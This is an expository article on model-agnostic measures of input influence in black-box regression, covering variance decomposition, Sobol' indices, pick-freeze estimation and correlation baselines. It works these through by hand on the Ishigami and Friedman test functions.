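# Model-agnostic measures of input influence in black-box regression, and how they are tested on synthetic functions

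## What does it mean for an input to drive a black-box model?

Regression is the task of predicting a number, such as a day's bicycle rentals or the drag on a wing, from other quantities called inputs (also features, predictors, covariates or factors). An analyst fits a model to past cases and then uses it to predict new ones. A linear model is easy to interpret because it multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so the coefficients show what each input contributes. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and neural networks can't be interpreted this way, and researchers call them black boxes. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, also apply the term to models whose workings can be inspected but are too complex for a person to follow.

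An influence measure gives each input a number for how much it drives the output. It is model-agnostic if an analyst can compute it from data, or from the model's outputs at chosen inputs, without looking inside the model. The same measure works for a forest, a neural network or a physics simulator. In real problems, the true influence of each input is rarely known, so researchers often test these measures on synthetic functions, which are formulas they write themselves and in which they deliberately include both relevant and irrelevant inputs.

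People who train models use influence measures to check what a model has learned from its data. Engineers' simulations can be so slow that they train a surrogate, a fast statistical stand-in for the simulator. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that the surrogate adds a second layer of opacity to the simulator's own. Modellers also use influence measures to hold constant or drop inputs that hardly matter, and to decide which new data would reduce uncertainty most. *The future of sensitivity analysis* lists both purposes. Scientists often care little about the model itself and use it to learn about the process that produced the data.

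### Two lines of work

Two research communities developed these measures, largely apart from each other. One works in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output responds to its inputs. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the field grew out of the design of laboratory and field experiments and moved into experiments on computer models. It took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, and its users now include hydrologists, nuclear safety engineers and economists. These analysts can usually run the simulator at any inputs they like, but they must decide how the inputs vary.

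Statisticians and machine learning researchers more often start from a table of data and a model fitted to it, and many of their measures concern predictive accuracy. A well-known example, introduced with random forests in 2001, is how much worse the predictions become when the values of one input are shuffled among the cases.

Scholbeck and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers recreated several tools that sensitivity analysts already had. Much of sensitivity analysis relies on splitting a function into the separate and joint effects of its inputs, an idea that goes back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. Machine learning researchers later redeveloped a version of this idea as partial dependence, the model's average prediction as a function of one input. Both fields adopted the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players, within a few years of each other.

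### The formula, the fitted model and the data

"Influence on the output" can refer to an input's role in any of three objects. The first is the generating function, the formula or natural process that produces the output. The second is the fitted model, which approximates that function. The third is the joint distribution of inputs and output, which describes which values occur together and how often.

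A small example shows how they differ. The output is y = x₁ + noise, where x₁ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.5. A second input, x₂, is an imperfect copy of x₁, with a copying error of standard deviation 0.1. One model uses x₁ as its prediction of y, and another uses x₂. Their expected squared errors are 0.25 and 0.26. On 100 test cases this difference is about as large as its own standard error, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either model, and training may well produce the one that uses x₂.

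In the generating function, x₁ has all the influence and x₂ has none. In the fitted model, the reverse is true. In the data, the two inputs have almost the same correlation with the output (0.894 and 0.890). All three descriptions are correct because they describe different things.

Different models can be equally accurate. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) studies a whole class of models at once and reports the least and the most that any well-performing model in the class relies on an input. In the example above, the range for x₁ would run from no reliance to complete reliance.

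A fitted model can also depend on the right inputs to the wrong degree. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, simulated a yes-or-no outcome that depended on two of 60 inputs. They defined an input's importance as the rise in mean squared error when it is unavailable for prediction. The importance of x₁ was 0.0710 under the best possible predictions for the population, 0.0708 for a logistic regression, whose form matched the generating function, and 0.0571 for a linear model, whose form did not. The linear model's figure correctly describes how much that model depends on x₁, but it is about a fifth lower than the importance of x₁ in the population.

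Whether a measure of influence should describe the model or the data depends on its purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model of five-year mortality on four inputs from a US health survey, leaving out body mass index. One method of assigning credit gave body mass index no credit. Another, which accounted for correlations among the inputs, gave it some credit even though the model does not use it. Chen and colleagues defend both methods. An applicant who has been refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model depends on, whereas a biologist looking for genes that affect drug response wants to learn about the patients rather than one particular model. The two methods agree when the inputs are independent, but researchers have long disagreed about which to use when inputs are correlated.

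### Main effects, interactions and single predictions

In the example y = x₁ + x₂² + x₃x₄, the four inputs are independent and each varies uniformly between −1 and 1. An input's main effect is what remains of its effect after averaging over the other inputs. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find the effect of any set of inputs by holding that set fixed, averaging the function over all other inputs, and subtracting the effects of all its smaller subsets.

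The average output here is 1/3. Holding x₁ fixed and averaging over the other inputs gives x₁ + 1/3, and subtracting the average output leaves x₁ as the main effect of x₁. The same steps give x₂² − 1/3 as the main effect of x₂, which is nonlinear but depends only on x₂. Averaging over x₄ multiplies x₃ by the mean of x₄, which is 0, so x₃ has no main effect, and neither does x₄ for the same reason. The product x₃x₄ is a pure interaction, a part of the output that depends on several inputs jointly and that no sum of separate effects can reproduce.

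This split depends on the range of the inputs as well as on the formula. If x₃ and x₄ vary between 0 and 1 instead, the main effect of x₃ is ½(x₃ − ½), and the interaction is only (x₃ − ½)(x₄ − ½). We therefore have to specify how the inputs vary before we can say how much of an input's influence is interaction. When the inputs are independent, the variances of the pieces add up to the variance of the output, which is the basis of the variance indices used in sensitivity analysis.

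Fitting a model can also introduce interactions. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) applied two interaction measures to a purely additive formula, and both returned exactly zero. On a random forest trained on 3,000 noisy cases from that formula, the same measures returned spurious interactions of about 0.07 and 0.04 standard deviations of the model's output. These interactions are present in the forest but not in the process it approximates.

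So far, influence has meant influence over the whole range of the inputs, which researchers call global. Local influence concerns a single prediction and can be quite different. In the earlier example with inputs between −1 and 1, one possible case has x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0.5. Replacing its x₃ with randomly drawn values lowers the output by 0.5 on average. But setting x₃ = 1 in randomly drawn cases changes their output by 0 on average, because x₄ is as often negative as positive. Oh calls the 0.5 the in-context effect and the 0 the standalone effect, and their difference is due to interaction. For engineering work, Palar and colleagues recommend global measures for screening out minor variables and checking that a surrogate is physically plausible, and local measures for examining a particular failure or a promising design.

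Global influence is ambiguous. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish an input's influence on the variance of the predictions from its influence on their error. Suppose a model has fitted some noise and predicts x₁ + 0.3x₅, where x₅ is independent of x₁ and the true output. The predictions vary with x₅, so x₅ influences their variance, but shuffling it does not change the expected error on new cases.

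### Five ways to have no influence

Two reasonable measures can disagree about the same model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a data scientist who trains a random forest on 731 days of bicycle rentals with 12 inputs. The forest explains 90% of the variance in test data. She ranks the inputs twice, once by shuffling each input and once by retraining the forest without it. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since 2011 are in the top six both times, but in a different order. Both rankings can be correct, because the two procedures measure different kinds of relevance.

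We can sort these kinds by asking when an input counts as having no influence. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes five answers.

| Notion | An input has no influence if … | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | the output has the same distribution at every value of the input, ignoring all other inputs | one of two fair coins, when the output is 1 if exactly one coin lands heads |
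| Conditional | the input adds no information about the output once all other inputs are known | a temperature in Fahrenheit, next to the same temperature in Celsius |
| Risk-based | the best models of a chosen class predict equally well without the input | an input that changes only the spread of the output, when the yardstick is squared error |
| Functional | changing this input alone never changes the value of the function | x₁ in f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ |
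| Causal | setting the input by intervention leaves the distribution of the output unchanged | a barometer reading, when the output is tomorrow's rainfall |

The difference between marginal and conditional influence matters when doctors choose tests. Ewald and colleagues observe that a doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease (marginal influence) and, separately, whether a given biomarker still needs to be measured when all the others are available (conditional influence). *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a software package for such measures, notes that the conditional question is harder to answer from data.

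The functional notion applies to whichever function the analyst examines, so an input can be irrelevant to the generating function but relevant to the fitted model, as x₂ is in the near-copy example. The notion also has local versions, which describe influence around a particular point. The slope of x₂² is zero at x₂ = 0, so a slope-based measure would be zero at that point, even though any move away from 0 changes the output.

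Raskutti and colleagues give small counterexamples to show that an input can be irrelevant under one notion and relevant under another. Let x₁ and x₂ be exact copies and let y = ½x₁ + ½x₂. Each input is conditionally irrelevant because the other already determines y. But the function depends on both, since it equals 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (2, 0). The conditional notion does not reflect this dependence because the point (2, 0) never occurs in the data. Inputs that are each conditionally irrelevant also can't always be removed together, since dropping both copies here would lose all the information about y.

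Risk-based influence depends on which models an analyst considers. Suppose x₁ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and x₂ and y both equal x₁². Then x₂ adds no information once x₁ is known, but an analyst restricted to linear models still needs it. A linear model that includes x₂ has zero error, while the best one without it is a constant with a mean squared error of 4/45, or about 0.09. Causal influence can also differ from conditional influence. If x changes m, and y depends directly only on m, then x has a causal effect on y but adds no information about y once m is known.

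In the coin example, fixing one coin by hand leaves the output at fifty-fifty, so each coin is causally irrelevant as well as marginally irrelevant by the definition in the table. In their simulations, however, Raskutti and colleagues classify inputs of this type as causally relevant. That classification requires a stricter definition that holds the other inputs fixed during the intervention.

Raskutti and colleagues prove that functional and conditional irrelevance coincide when the output is an exact and sufficiently smooth function of the inputs and no input is redundant. They also prove that marginal and causal irrelevance coincide when the input's values are assigned at random. A synthetic test can meet both conditions by drawing the inputs independently and computing the output from a formula. An input that is not in the formula then has no influence in any of the five senses, but the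 notions can still differ for inputs in the formula, as they do for the two coins.

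## How can a formula supply a known answer?

To say how much each input in a formula matters, we need a definition of influence that we can calculate from the formula and the distribution of its inputs. Sensitivity analysts usually divide up the variance of the output, which they can do exactly for many simple formulas using ordinary integrals.

### Splitting a function into uncorrelated pieces

Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) writes a function as the sum of a constant, a main effect for each input, an interaction for each pair of inputs, an interaction for each triple, and so on. With three inputs, the sum is

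f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₁₃(x₁, x₃) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃) + f₁₂₃(x₁, x₂, x₃).

A function of d inputs has 2ᵈ pieces, so there are 8 for three inputs and 1,024 for ten. The constant f₀ is the average output, and the other pieces come from the averaging and subtracting described earlier. For example, f₁₃(x₁, x₃) is the average output at given values of x₁ and x₃, minus f₁, f₃ and f₀.

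Many other sums would reproduce the function, because we could move any part of f₁ into f₁₂, which may also depend on x₁. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) rules this out by requiring every piece except the constant to average to zero over each of its own inputs, whatever the values of the others. If f₁₂ contained a part that depended only on x₁, averaging f₁₂ over x₂ would leave that part instead of giving zero, so the part has to go into f₁.

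The condition also makes the pieces uncorrelated. For any two different pieces, at least one input appears in one but not the other. To find the average of their product, we can average over that input first. The piece without the input stays constant during this step and the other averages to zero, so the product averages to zero. Every piece except the constant has a mean of zero, and the constant has no variance, so the covariance of any two pieces is zero. They can still be dependent, since f₁ and f₁₂, for example, both change with x₁.

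This argument needs independent inputs, because averaging over one input would otherwise change the distribution of the others. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that the variance split fails for dependent inputs because the pieces are not orthogonal.

The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances. In the earlier example y = x₁ + x₂² + x₃x₄, with all inputs uniform between −1 and 1, the main effect of x₁ has variance 1/3, the main effect of x₂ has variance 4/45, and the interaction between x₃ and x₄ has variance 1/9. The total is 8/15, so x₁ alone accounts for 62.5% of the output variance, x₂ alone for 16.7%, and the interaction for 20.8%.

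### First-order and total indices

The Soviet mathematician Ilya Sobol' proved the decomposition theorem and proposed a way to estimate influence by random sampling in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990). Analysts now call each piece's share of the output variance a Sobol' index. A function with ten inputs has 1,023 of these indices, so they usually report only two numbers for each input.

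The first-order index is the share due to the input's main effect:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y).

Here E[y | xᵢ] is the average output at a given value of xᵢ. The total index is the combined share of every piece that contains the input, including all its interactions:

STᵢ = E[Var(y | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(y).

The first-order index Sᵢ is the share of the output variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the exact value of xᵢ. STᵢ is the share that would remain, on average, if we learned the exact value of every other input. The UQTestFuns *Tutorial*, part of the documentation for a Python collection of test functions, links Sᵢ to prioritising inputs, for example when deciding which one to measure more precisely.

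The total index is the better guide to which inputs can be held constant, because a small first-order index does not guarantee that the error will be small. Sobol′ measures this error as the mean squared difference between the original and simplified functions, divided by the output variance. He proves that it is never smaller than the total index of the inputs held constant. If the constants are drawn at random from the inputs' distribution, there is at least an even chance that the error is below three times the total index. An input with a total index of 0.01 is therefore fairly safe to fix, since at least half of its possible values give an error below 3% of the output variance.

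An input's total index is at least as large as its first-order index, and the two are equal when the input has no interactions with other inputs. First-order indices sum to at most 1, and any shortfall is the share of variance due to interactions. Total indices sum to at least 1 because each interaction is counted once for every input involved.

Sobol′ warns that first-order indices are not enough to rank inputs when their sum is well below 1. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, give an extreme example, a function equal to 0.2x₁ + 5x₂ when x₃ is positive and 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ otherwise, with all inputs uniform between −1 and 1. The effect of x₂ reverses with the sign of x₃, so it averages to zero. The exact first-order indices are 0.0016 for x₁ and 0 for the other two, while the total indices are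 0.0016 for x₁ and 0.998 for each of the others. The input with the largest first-order index is therefore by far the least important by the total index. When Palar and colleagues estimated the first-order indices from a million samples, they got 0.001 for x₁, 0.004 for x₂ and 0.001 for x₃. We can tell that sampling error put x₂ ahead of x₁ only because we know the exact values.

### The Ishigami function

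Ishigami and Homma introduced a three-input test function in 1990:

f = sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁,

with independent inputs that are uniform between −π and π. By 2008 most comparisons of sensitivity algorithms included it, according to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Stochastic Computer Models with joint metamodels* (2008). It is still one of the two main benchmarks in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026). The function is strongly nonlinear and has a large interaction, yet we can work out every index by hand.

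The constant term f₀ is the mean output. Over a full period, the sine averages to 0 and its square averages to 1/2, so the terms with sin x₁ average to 0 and f₀ = 7/2 = 3.5.

To find the main effect of x₁, we hold x₁ fixed and average over the other two inputs. The middle term becomes 3.5. The average of x₃⁴ is π⁴/5, or about 19.48, so the last term becomes 1.948 sin x₁. Adding the first term, sin x₁, and subtracting the constant 3.5 leaves 2.948 sin x₁. Since sin x₁ has variance 1/2, the variance of this main effect is 4.346.

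Averaging over x₁ removes the first and last terms and leaves 7 sin² x₂. Subtracting the mean, 3.5, gives the main effect of x₂, 7 sin² x₂ − 3.5. This equals −3.5 cos 2x₂, whose variance is 3.5²/2 = 6.125.

The only term with x₃ also contains sin x₁, which averages to zero. The mean output is 3.5 at every value of x₃, so x₃ has no main effect.

Averaging over x₂ and subtracting the constant and the main effects leaves the interaction of x₁ and x₃, which is 0.1(x₃⁴ − π⁴/5) sin x₁. Its two factors are independent with mean zero, so we can multiply their variances. The variance of x₃⁴ is π⁸/9 − π⁸/25 and that of sin x₁ is 1/2, so the interaction's variance is 0.01 × (π⁸/9 − π⁸/25) × 1/2 = 3.374.

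There are no other interactions, because x₂ appears only in a term of its own.

| Piece | Formula | Variance | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x₁ | 2.948 sin x₁ | 4.346 | 0.314 |
| Main effect of x₂ | −3.5 cos 2x₂ | 6.125 | 0.442 |
| Main effect of x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction of x₁ and x₃ | 0.1(x₃⁴ − π⁴/5) sin x₁ | 3.374 | 0.244 |
| Whole function | | 13.845 | 1 |

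The first-order indices are 0.314, 0.442 and 0. Adding the interaction's share to both x₁ and x₃ gives total indices of 0.558, 0.442 and 0.244. The general formulas in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (2019) give the same values.

The most influential input is x₂ by the first-order index and x₁ by the total index, and both rankings are correct. An analyst who can learn the exact value of only one input should choose x₂, which would leave an average variance of 7.72, compared with 9.50 for x₁. If she can learn all but one, missing x₁ would leave the most variance, an average of 7.72, compared with 6.125 for x₂ and 3.374 for x₃. Anyone who tests an influence measure on this function therefore has to decide in advance which ranking the measure should reproduce, since one that puts x₁ first may be working as intended.

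The two indices differ most for x₃. The part of the output that depends on x₁ ranges from −1 to 1 at x₃ = 0 and from −10.74 to 10.74 at x₃ = π. The first-order index of x₃ is zero because changing x₃ changes the spread of the output but not its mean. A zero first-order index is therefore a weaker condition than marginal irrelevance, which requires the whole distribution of the output to stay the same.

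The 2008 paper on stochastic computer models treats x₃ as an input that the modeller cannot observe. The best prediction from x₁ and x₂ is then (1 + π⁴/50) sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂. The variation this prediction misses looks like noise and makes up 24.4% of the output variance, which is the total index of x₃. For a given x₁, the apparent noise has variance 6.75 sin² x₁, so it is largest where sin x₁ is near 1 or −1 and zero where sin x₁ is zero.

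These answers depend on the constants in the formula. Simon Fraser University's *Ishigami Function* lists papers that multiply the last term by 0.1 and one that uses 0.05. With 0.05, the output variance falls to 8.917. The first-order indices become 0.219, 0.687 and 0, and the total indices become 0.313, 0.687 and 0.095, so x₂ ranks first on both. The two indices rank different inputs first only when the constant is between about 0.086 and 0.128. UQTestFuns' *Ishigami Function* gives general formulas for any constants, but the reference variance it prints, 8.917, is the value for 0.05. A tester who compared it with results for 0.1 would wrongly suspect an error.

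The input ranges matter too, as they did for the product x₃x₄ earlier. If x₃ varied only between −1 and 1, x₂ would account for 92% of the output variance and the total index of x₃ would be below 0.0001.

### The Friedman function

Another common test function comes from statistics. It is named after the statistician Jerome Friedman:

f = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅,

with independent inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1. It combines an interaction, a curved effect and two linear effects of different sizes.

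An early version appears in *Multidimensional Additive Spline Approximation* (Friedman, Grosse and Stuetzle, 1983), which credits it to work by Friedman from 1979. It has six inputs, and the sixth has a coefficient of zero. Friedman and colleagues drew 200 random points, added normal noise with variance 1 to the outputs, and used the data to test a method for fitting curved surfaces. Because they knew the formula, they could match terms in the fitted model to parts of the formula. One fitted term captured the linear part, another the quadratic effect of x₃, and two more the interaction of x₁ and x₂.

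A later version has ten inputs, five of which are irrelevant. Rasmussen's *add10 dataset* (1996) provides 9,792 cases generated this way, again with noise of variance 1. Rasmussen traces the function to a 1988 technical report by Friedman.

Most of the decomposition is easy because x₃, x₄ and x₅ each appear in a separate term. An input distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so 10x₄ has variance 100/12 = 8.33 and 5x₅ has variance 25/12 = 2.08. The variance of the x₃ term is 400 × (1/80 − 1/144) = 2.22.

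For the sine term, holding x₁ fixed and averaging over x₂ gives 10(1 − cos πx₁)/(πx₁). This curve rises from 0 at x₁ = 0 to about 7.2 near x₁ = 0.74, then falls to 6.4 at x₁ = 1. Its variance is 4.70. Because x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable in the formula, the main effect of x₂ has the same variance. The sine term as a whole has variance 11.19, which leaves 11.19 − 2 × 4.70 = 1.79 for the interaction. The variance of the whole function is 23.83.

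| Input | Variance of main effect | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4.70 | 0.197 | 0.272 |
| x₂ | 4.70 | 0.197 | 0.272 |
| x₃ | 2.22 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| x₄ | 8.33 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| x₅ | 2.08 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| x₆ to x₁₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike with the Ishigami function, both indices rank this function's inputs in the same order: x₄, then x₁ and x₂ tied, then x₃, then x₅. The ranking alone therefore can't show whether a measure responds only to main effects or also to interactions. Interactions account for just 7.5% of the variance, so a purely additive model could explain the other 92.5%.

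Small estimation errors can also change the apparent order of the inputs. The exact indices of x₁ and x₂ are equal, and those of x₃ and x₅ are only 0.006 apart. Palar and colleagues estimated the first-order indices as 0.195, 0.198, 0.091, 0.348 and 0.086, using −5x₅ in place of 5x₅, which reverses the direction of the effect but doesn't change the variances. Their estimates are all within 0.003 of the exact values but put x₂ slightly ahead of x₁, so scoring a method on the order of these two inputs would reward chance.

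The noise raises the output variance from 23.83 to 24.83. The indices in the table describe the function without noise. If we divide by the variance of the noisy output instead, every index falls by about 4% and the ranking stays the same. The index of x₄, for example, drops from 0.350 to 0.336. A finite sample adds further variation. In the 200 cases from 1983, the average squared distance from the mean was 26.75, although the expected value is close to 24.8.

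### Estimating the indices from outputs alone

A simulator or fitted model usually has no formula that we can integrate by hand. If we can evaluate it at any inputs we choose, we can estimate the indices by random sampling. We can check how accurate this method is by applying it to test functions whose exact indices we know.

To estimate a first-order index, we evaluate the function twice, keeping xᵢ the same and independently redrawing all other inputs. The covariance of the two outputs equals the variance of the main effect, because once xᵢ is fixed, the outputs are independent and both have expected value E[y | xᵢ]. Their expected product is therefore E[y | xᵢ]², and averaging this over xᵢ and subtracting f₀² gives the variance of E[y | xᵢ]. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2022), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, call this estimation procedure the pick-freeze method.

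For the total index, we redraw only xᵢ and keep the other inputs fixed. The outputs before and after the change are then independent draws from the same distribution, so their squared difference is on average twice the variance of that distribution. Half the mean squared difference therefore gives the variance due to xᵢ, including its interactions with other inputs.

A common design gets both estimates from two random samples by exchanging one column at a time:

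1. Draw N random input points and write them as the rows of a matrix A, with one column for each input. Draw N more points independently and write them as a matrix B.
2. For each input i, make a copy of A and replace its column i with column i of B. Call the result Aᵢ.
3. Evaluate the function at every row of A, B and all the matrices Aᵢ.
4. For each row, multiply f(B) by the difference f(Aᵢ) − f(A). The average of these products estimates the variance of the main effect. Rows of B and Aᵢ share only xᵢ, whereas rows of A and B share nothing, so subtracting f(A) removes the squared mean.
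5. For each row, square the difference f(A) − f(Aᵢ) and halve it. The average estimates the variance of all pieces that contain xᵢ.
6. Divide both averages by the sample variance of the output.

Suppose the first row of A for the Ishigami function is (1.0, 0.5, 2.0) and the first row of B is (−0.5, 1.2, −3.0). Replacing x₃ in the A row with its value from B gives the exchanged row (1.0, 0.5, −3.0). The outputs are 3.80 for A, 1.72 for B and 9.27 for the exchanged row. This row contributes half of (3.80 − 9.27)², or about 15.0, to the total-index average, and 1.72 × (9.27 − 3.80), or about 9.4, to the first-order average. Over many rows, the total-index average settles near 3.374, while the first-order average settles near zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel.

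If an input doesn't appear in the function, exchanging its column doesn't change the output, so every difference in steps 4 and 5 is zero and both estimates are exactly zero for any sample size. A simpler first-order estimate, which averages the products f(B)f(Aᵢ) and subtracts the squared mean, generally gives a small nonzero value for an irrelevant input. Sobol′ notes that estimates of this kind can lose accuracy when the mean output is large, and suggests first subtracting a rough value of the mean from the function. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) tests its estimators on an Ishigami function with an added constant. The constant doesn't change the exact indices but can affect the accuracy of the estimates.

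Sobol′ also proves that the basic product formula is at least as precise as the basic squared-difference formula for the first-order variance, and that the reverse holds for the total variance. This supports using a different type of formula for each index.

The design needs N evaluations for A, N for B and N for each of the d exchanged matrices, or N(d + 2) in all. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) reports an Ishigami run with 25,000 evaluations, or N = 5,000 for three inputs. The estimated first-order indices summed to 0.768, and the exact sum is 0.756. With the same N, the ten-input Friedman function would need 60,000 evaluations. Random sampling error shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes about four times as many evaluations. Estimates usually converge faster when the sample points cover the input space more evenly than random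 ones do.

Researchers have tried to get more accuracy from the same number of evaluations. The estimators proposed in the 2020 paper need 2N(d + 1) evaluations, so its comparison gives the older estimators twice the sample size. With N = 64 and three inputs, the new estimators use 512 evaluations and the old ones use 640. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, judged designs for the total index by how close their estimates came to the exact values for test functions. The two-matrix design did better than designs with more matrices.

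If each simulator run takes hours, analysts can train a surrogate on a few runs and compute the indices from the surrogate. The indices then describe the surrogate and include its errors. *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel* (2008) tests this approach against the exact Ishigami indices, using a Gaussian process, a model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The paper compares indices based only on the predictions with indices that also use the uncertainty. The two agreed when the surrogate explained more than 80% of the variance. With less accurate surrogates, the indices that used the uncertainty varied less between samples. In the 2026 paper on observational data, estimates from random forests were moderately too high for the most influential inputs in some settings, but the ranking was correct.

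The number of inputs can also make column exchange impractical. Gamboa and colleagues consider a model with 99 inputs and a budget of 1,000 evaluations. Estimating even just the first-order indices takes one base sample and one exchanged sample for each input, or 100 samples in all, so each index is estimated from samples of only 10 points. Column exchange also requires outputs at input combinations that we choose, and a table of past measurements rarely contains them. For these cases, Gamboa and colleagues developed a rank-based estimator that computes all the first-order indices from a single ordinary sample.

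## How much does a correlation with the output reveal?

The quickest way to estimate influence is to correlate each input with the output, which takes one pass through the data. It requires neither a black-box model nor outputs at specially chosen input combinations, so it also works on past measurements. Researchers therefore often use correlation as a baseline that more demanding influence measures should outperform.

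### Four coefficients

Pearson's correlation coefficient divides the covariance of an input and the output by the product of their standard deviations:

r = Cov(x, y) / (SD(x) · SD(y)).

The correlation lies between −1 and 1 and reaches either end only when all the points lie on a sloping straight line. The sign gives the direction of the trend, so comparisons of influence use the absolute value or the square. The square is the share of the output variance that a straight line in x explains.

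Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks instead of values. It equals 1 for any relationship that always increases. If x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y = x⁵, Pearson's coefficient is 0.82 and Spearman's is 1. MohammadZadeh Eivaghi and Aliyari Shoorehdeli (2024), in *Dynamic Importance Learning using Fisher Information Matrix (FIM) for Nonlinear Dynamic Mapping*, describe rank correlation as an alternative for nonlinear models. However, it helps only if the output mostly rises or mostly falls with the input.

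To get standardised regression coefficients, we fit a linear model to all inputs at once and multiply each coefficient by SD(x)/SD(y). Without this scaling, the coefficients depend on units. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, gives the example of height, whose coefficient grows a hundredfold when the unit changes from centimetres to metres. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the standardised coefficients equal Pearson's correlations, and their squares sum to R², the share of variance that the linear model explains. If the inputs are correlated, the coefficients differ from the correlations, because each correlation is calculated from one input alone, while a regression coefficient holds the other inputs fixed.

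Partial rank correlation also adjusts for the other inputs. We replace all values with ranks, regress the input's ranks on those of the other inputs, do the same for the output's ranks, and correlate the two sets of residuals. The result measures how closely the output follows the input after this adjustment, not how much the input contributes. Suppose y = 10x₁ + 0.1x₂, with independent inputs of equal variance. The plain correlations are 0.99995 and 0.01. The partial correlations (without ranks) are both 1, because subtracting the effect of one input leaves an exact linear function of the other.

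### Pearson's coefficient on the two standard functions

For the Ishigami function, the covariance of x₁ with the output equals the covariance of x₁ with its main effect, 2.948 sin x₁. The average of x₁ sin x₁ between −π and π is 1, so the covariance is 2.948. The standard deviations are 1.814 for x₁ and 3.721 for the output, which gives r = 0.437. The term with x₂ has the same value at x₂ and −x₂, so their contributions to the covariance cancel and the correlation is zero. The correlation for x₃ is also zero.

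For the Friedman function, x₄ and x₅ have linear effects, so their correlations with the output, 0.591 and 0.296, are the square roots of their first-order indices. The quadratic effect of x₃ is symmetric about 0.5, so its correlation is zero. The sine term has mean 5.247, so its covariance with x₁ is 10/π − 5.247/2 = 0.560. This gives a correlation with the output of 0.397 for x₁ and, by symmetry, for x₂.

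| Input | Correlation | Squared correlation | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishigami x₁ | 0.437 | 0.191 | 0.314 | 0.558 |
| Ishigami x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| Ishigami x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.244 |
| Friedman x₁ and x₂, each | 0.397 | 0.158 | 0.197 | 0.272 |
| Friedman x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| Friedman x₄ | 0.591 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Friedman x₅ | 0.296 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.087 |

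On the Ishigami function, the input with the largest first-order index has zero correlation with the output. On the Friedman function, x₃ is the only relevant input with zero correlation, the same score as the five irrelevant inputs. In a sample, these correlations are not exactly zero. The correlation of an unrelated input varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.07 for 200 cases, so x₅ would stand out clearly from the irrelevant inputs but x₃ would not.

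Spearman's rank correlation is also zero for the Ishigami x₂ and x₃, because the distribution of the output is the same at x₂ and −x₂, and at x₃ and −x₃. The same argument applies to the Friedman x₃.

A low R² suggests that the correlations miss some of the inputs' influence. The squared correlations sum to an R² of 0.191 for the Ishigami function and 0.753 for the Friedman function, so a linear model leaves 81% of the variance unexplained in the first and 25% in the second. A low R² is harder to interpret when the data are noisy, because noise also lowers it.

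### The correlation ratio

According to Plischke's *Computing Global Sensitivity Measures from Given Samples*, Karl Pearson introduced the correlation ratio in 1905 because he knew that his correlation coefficient could miss curved relationships. To compute the ratio, we sort the cases into classes by the value of the input, average the output within each class, and divide the variance of these averages by the variance of the output. As the classes become narrower and the sample grows, the ratio approaches Var(E[y | x])/Var(y), the first-order index.

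We can now show that a squared correlation never exceeds the first-order index. Let m(x) be the average output at a given x. The output's deviations from m(x) average to zero at every x, so they add nothing to the covariance, and Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, m(x)). Substituting this into the definition of r gives

r² = [correlation of x with m(x)]² × Var(m(x))/Var(y).

The second factor is the first-order index. The first factor is a squared correlation, so it is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if m(x) is a straight line. For the Ishigami x₁, the first factor is 6/π², or 0.608, and multiplying it by the first-order index of 0.314 gives the 0.191 in the table. For the Friedman x₁, the first factor is 0.80. The proof doesn't need independent inputs, but with dependent inputs the first-order index is no longer one input's share in a sum of separate variances.

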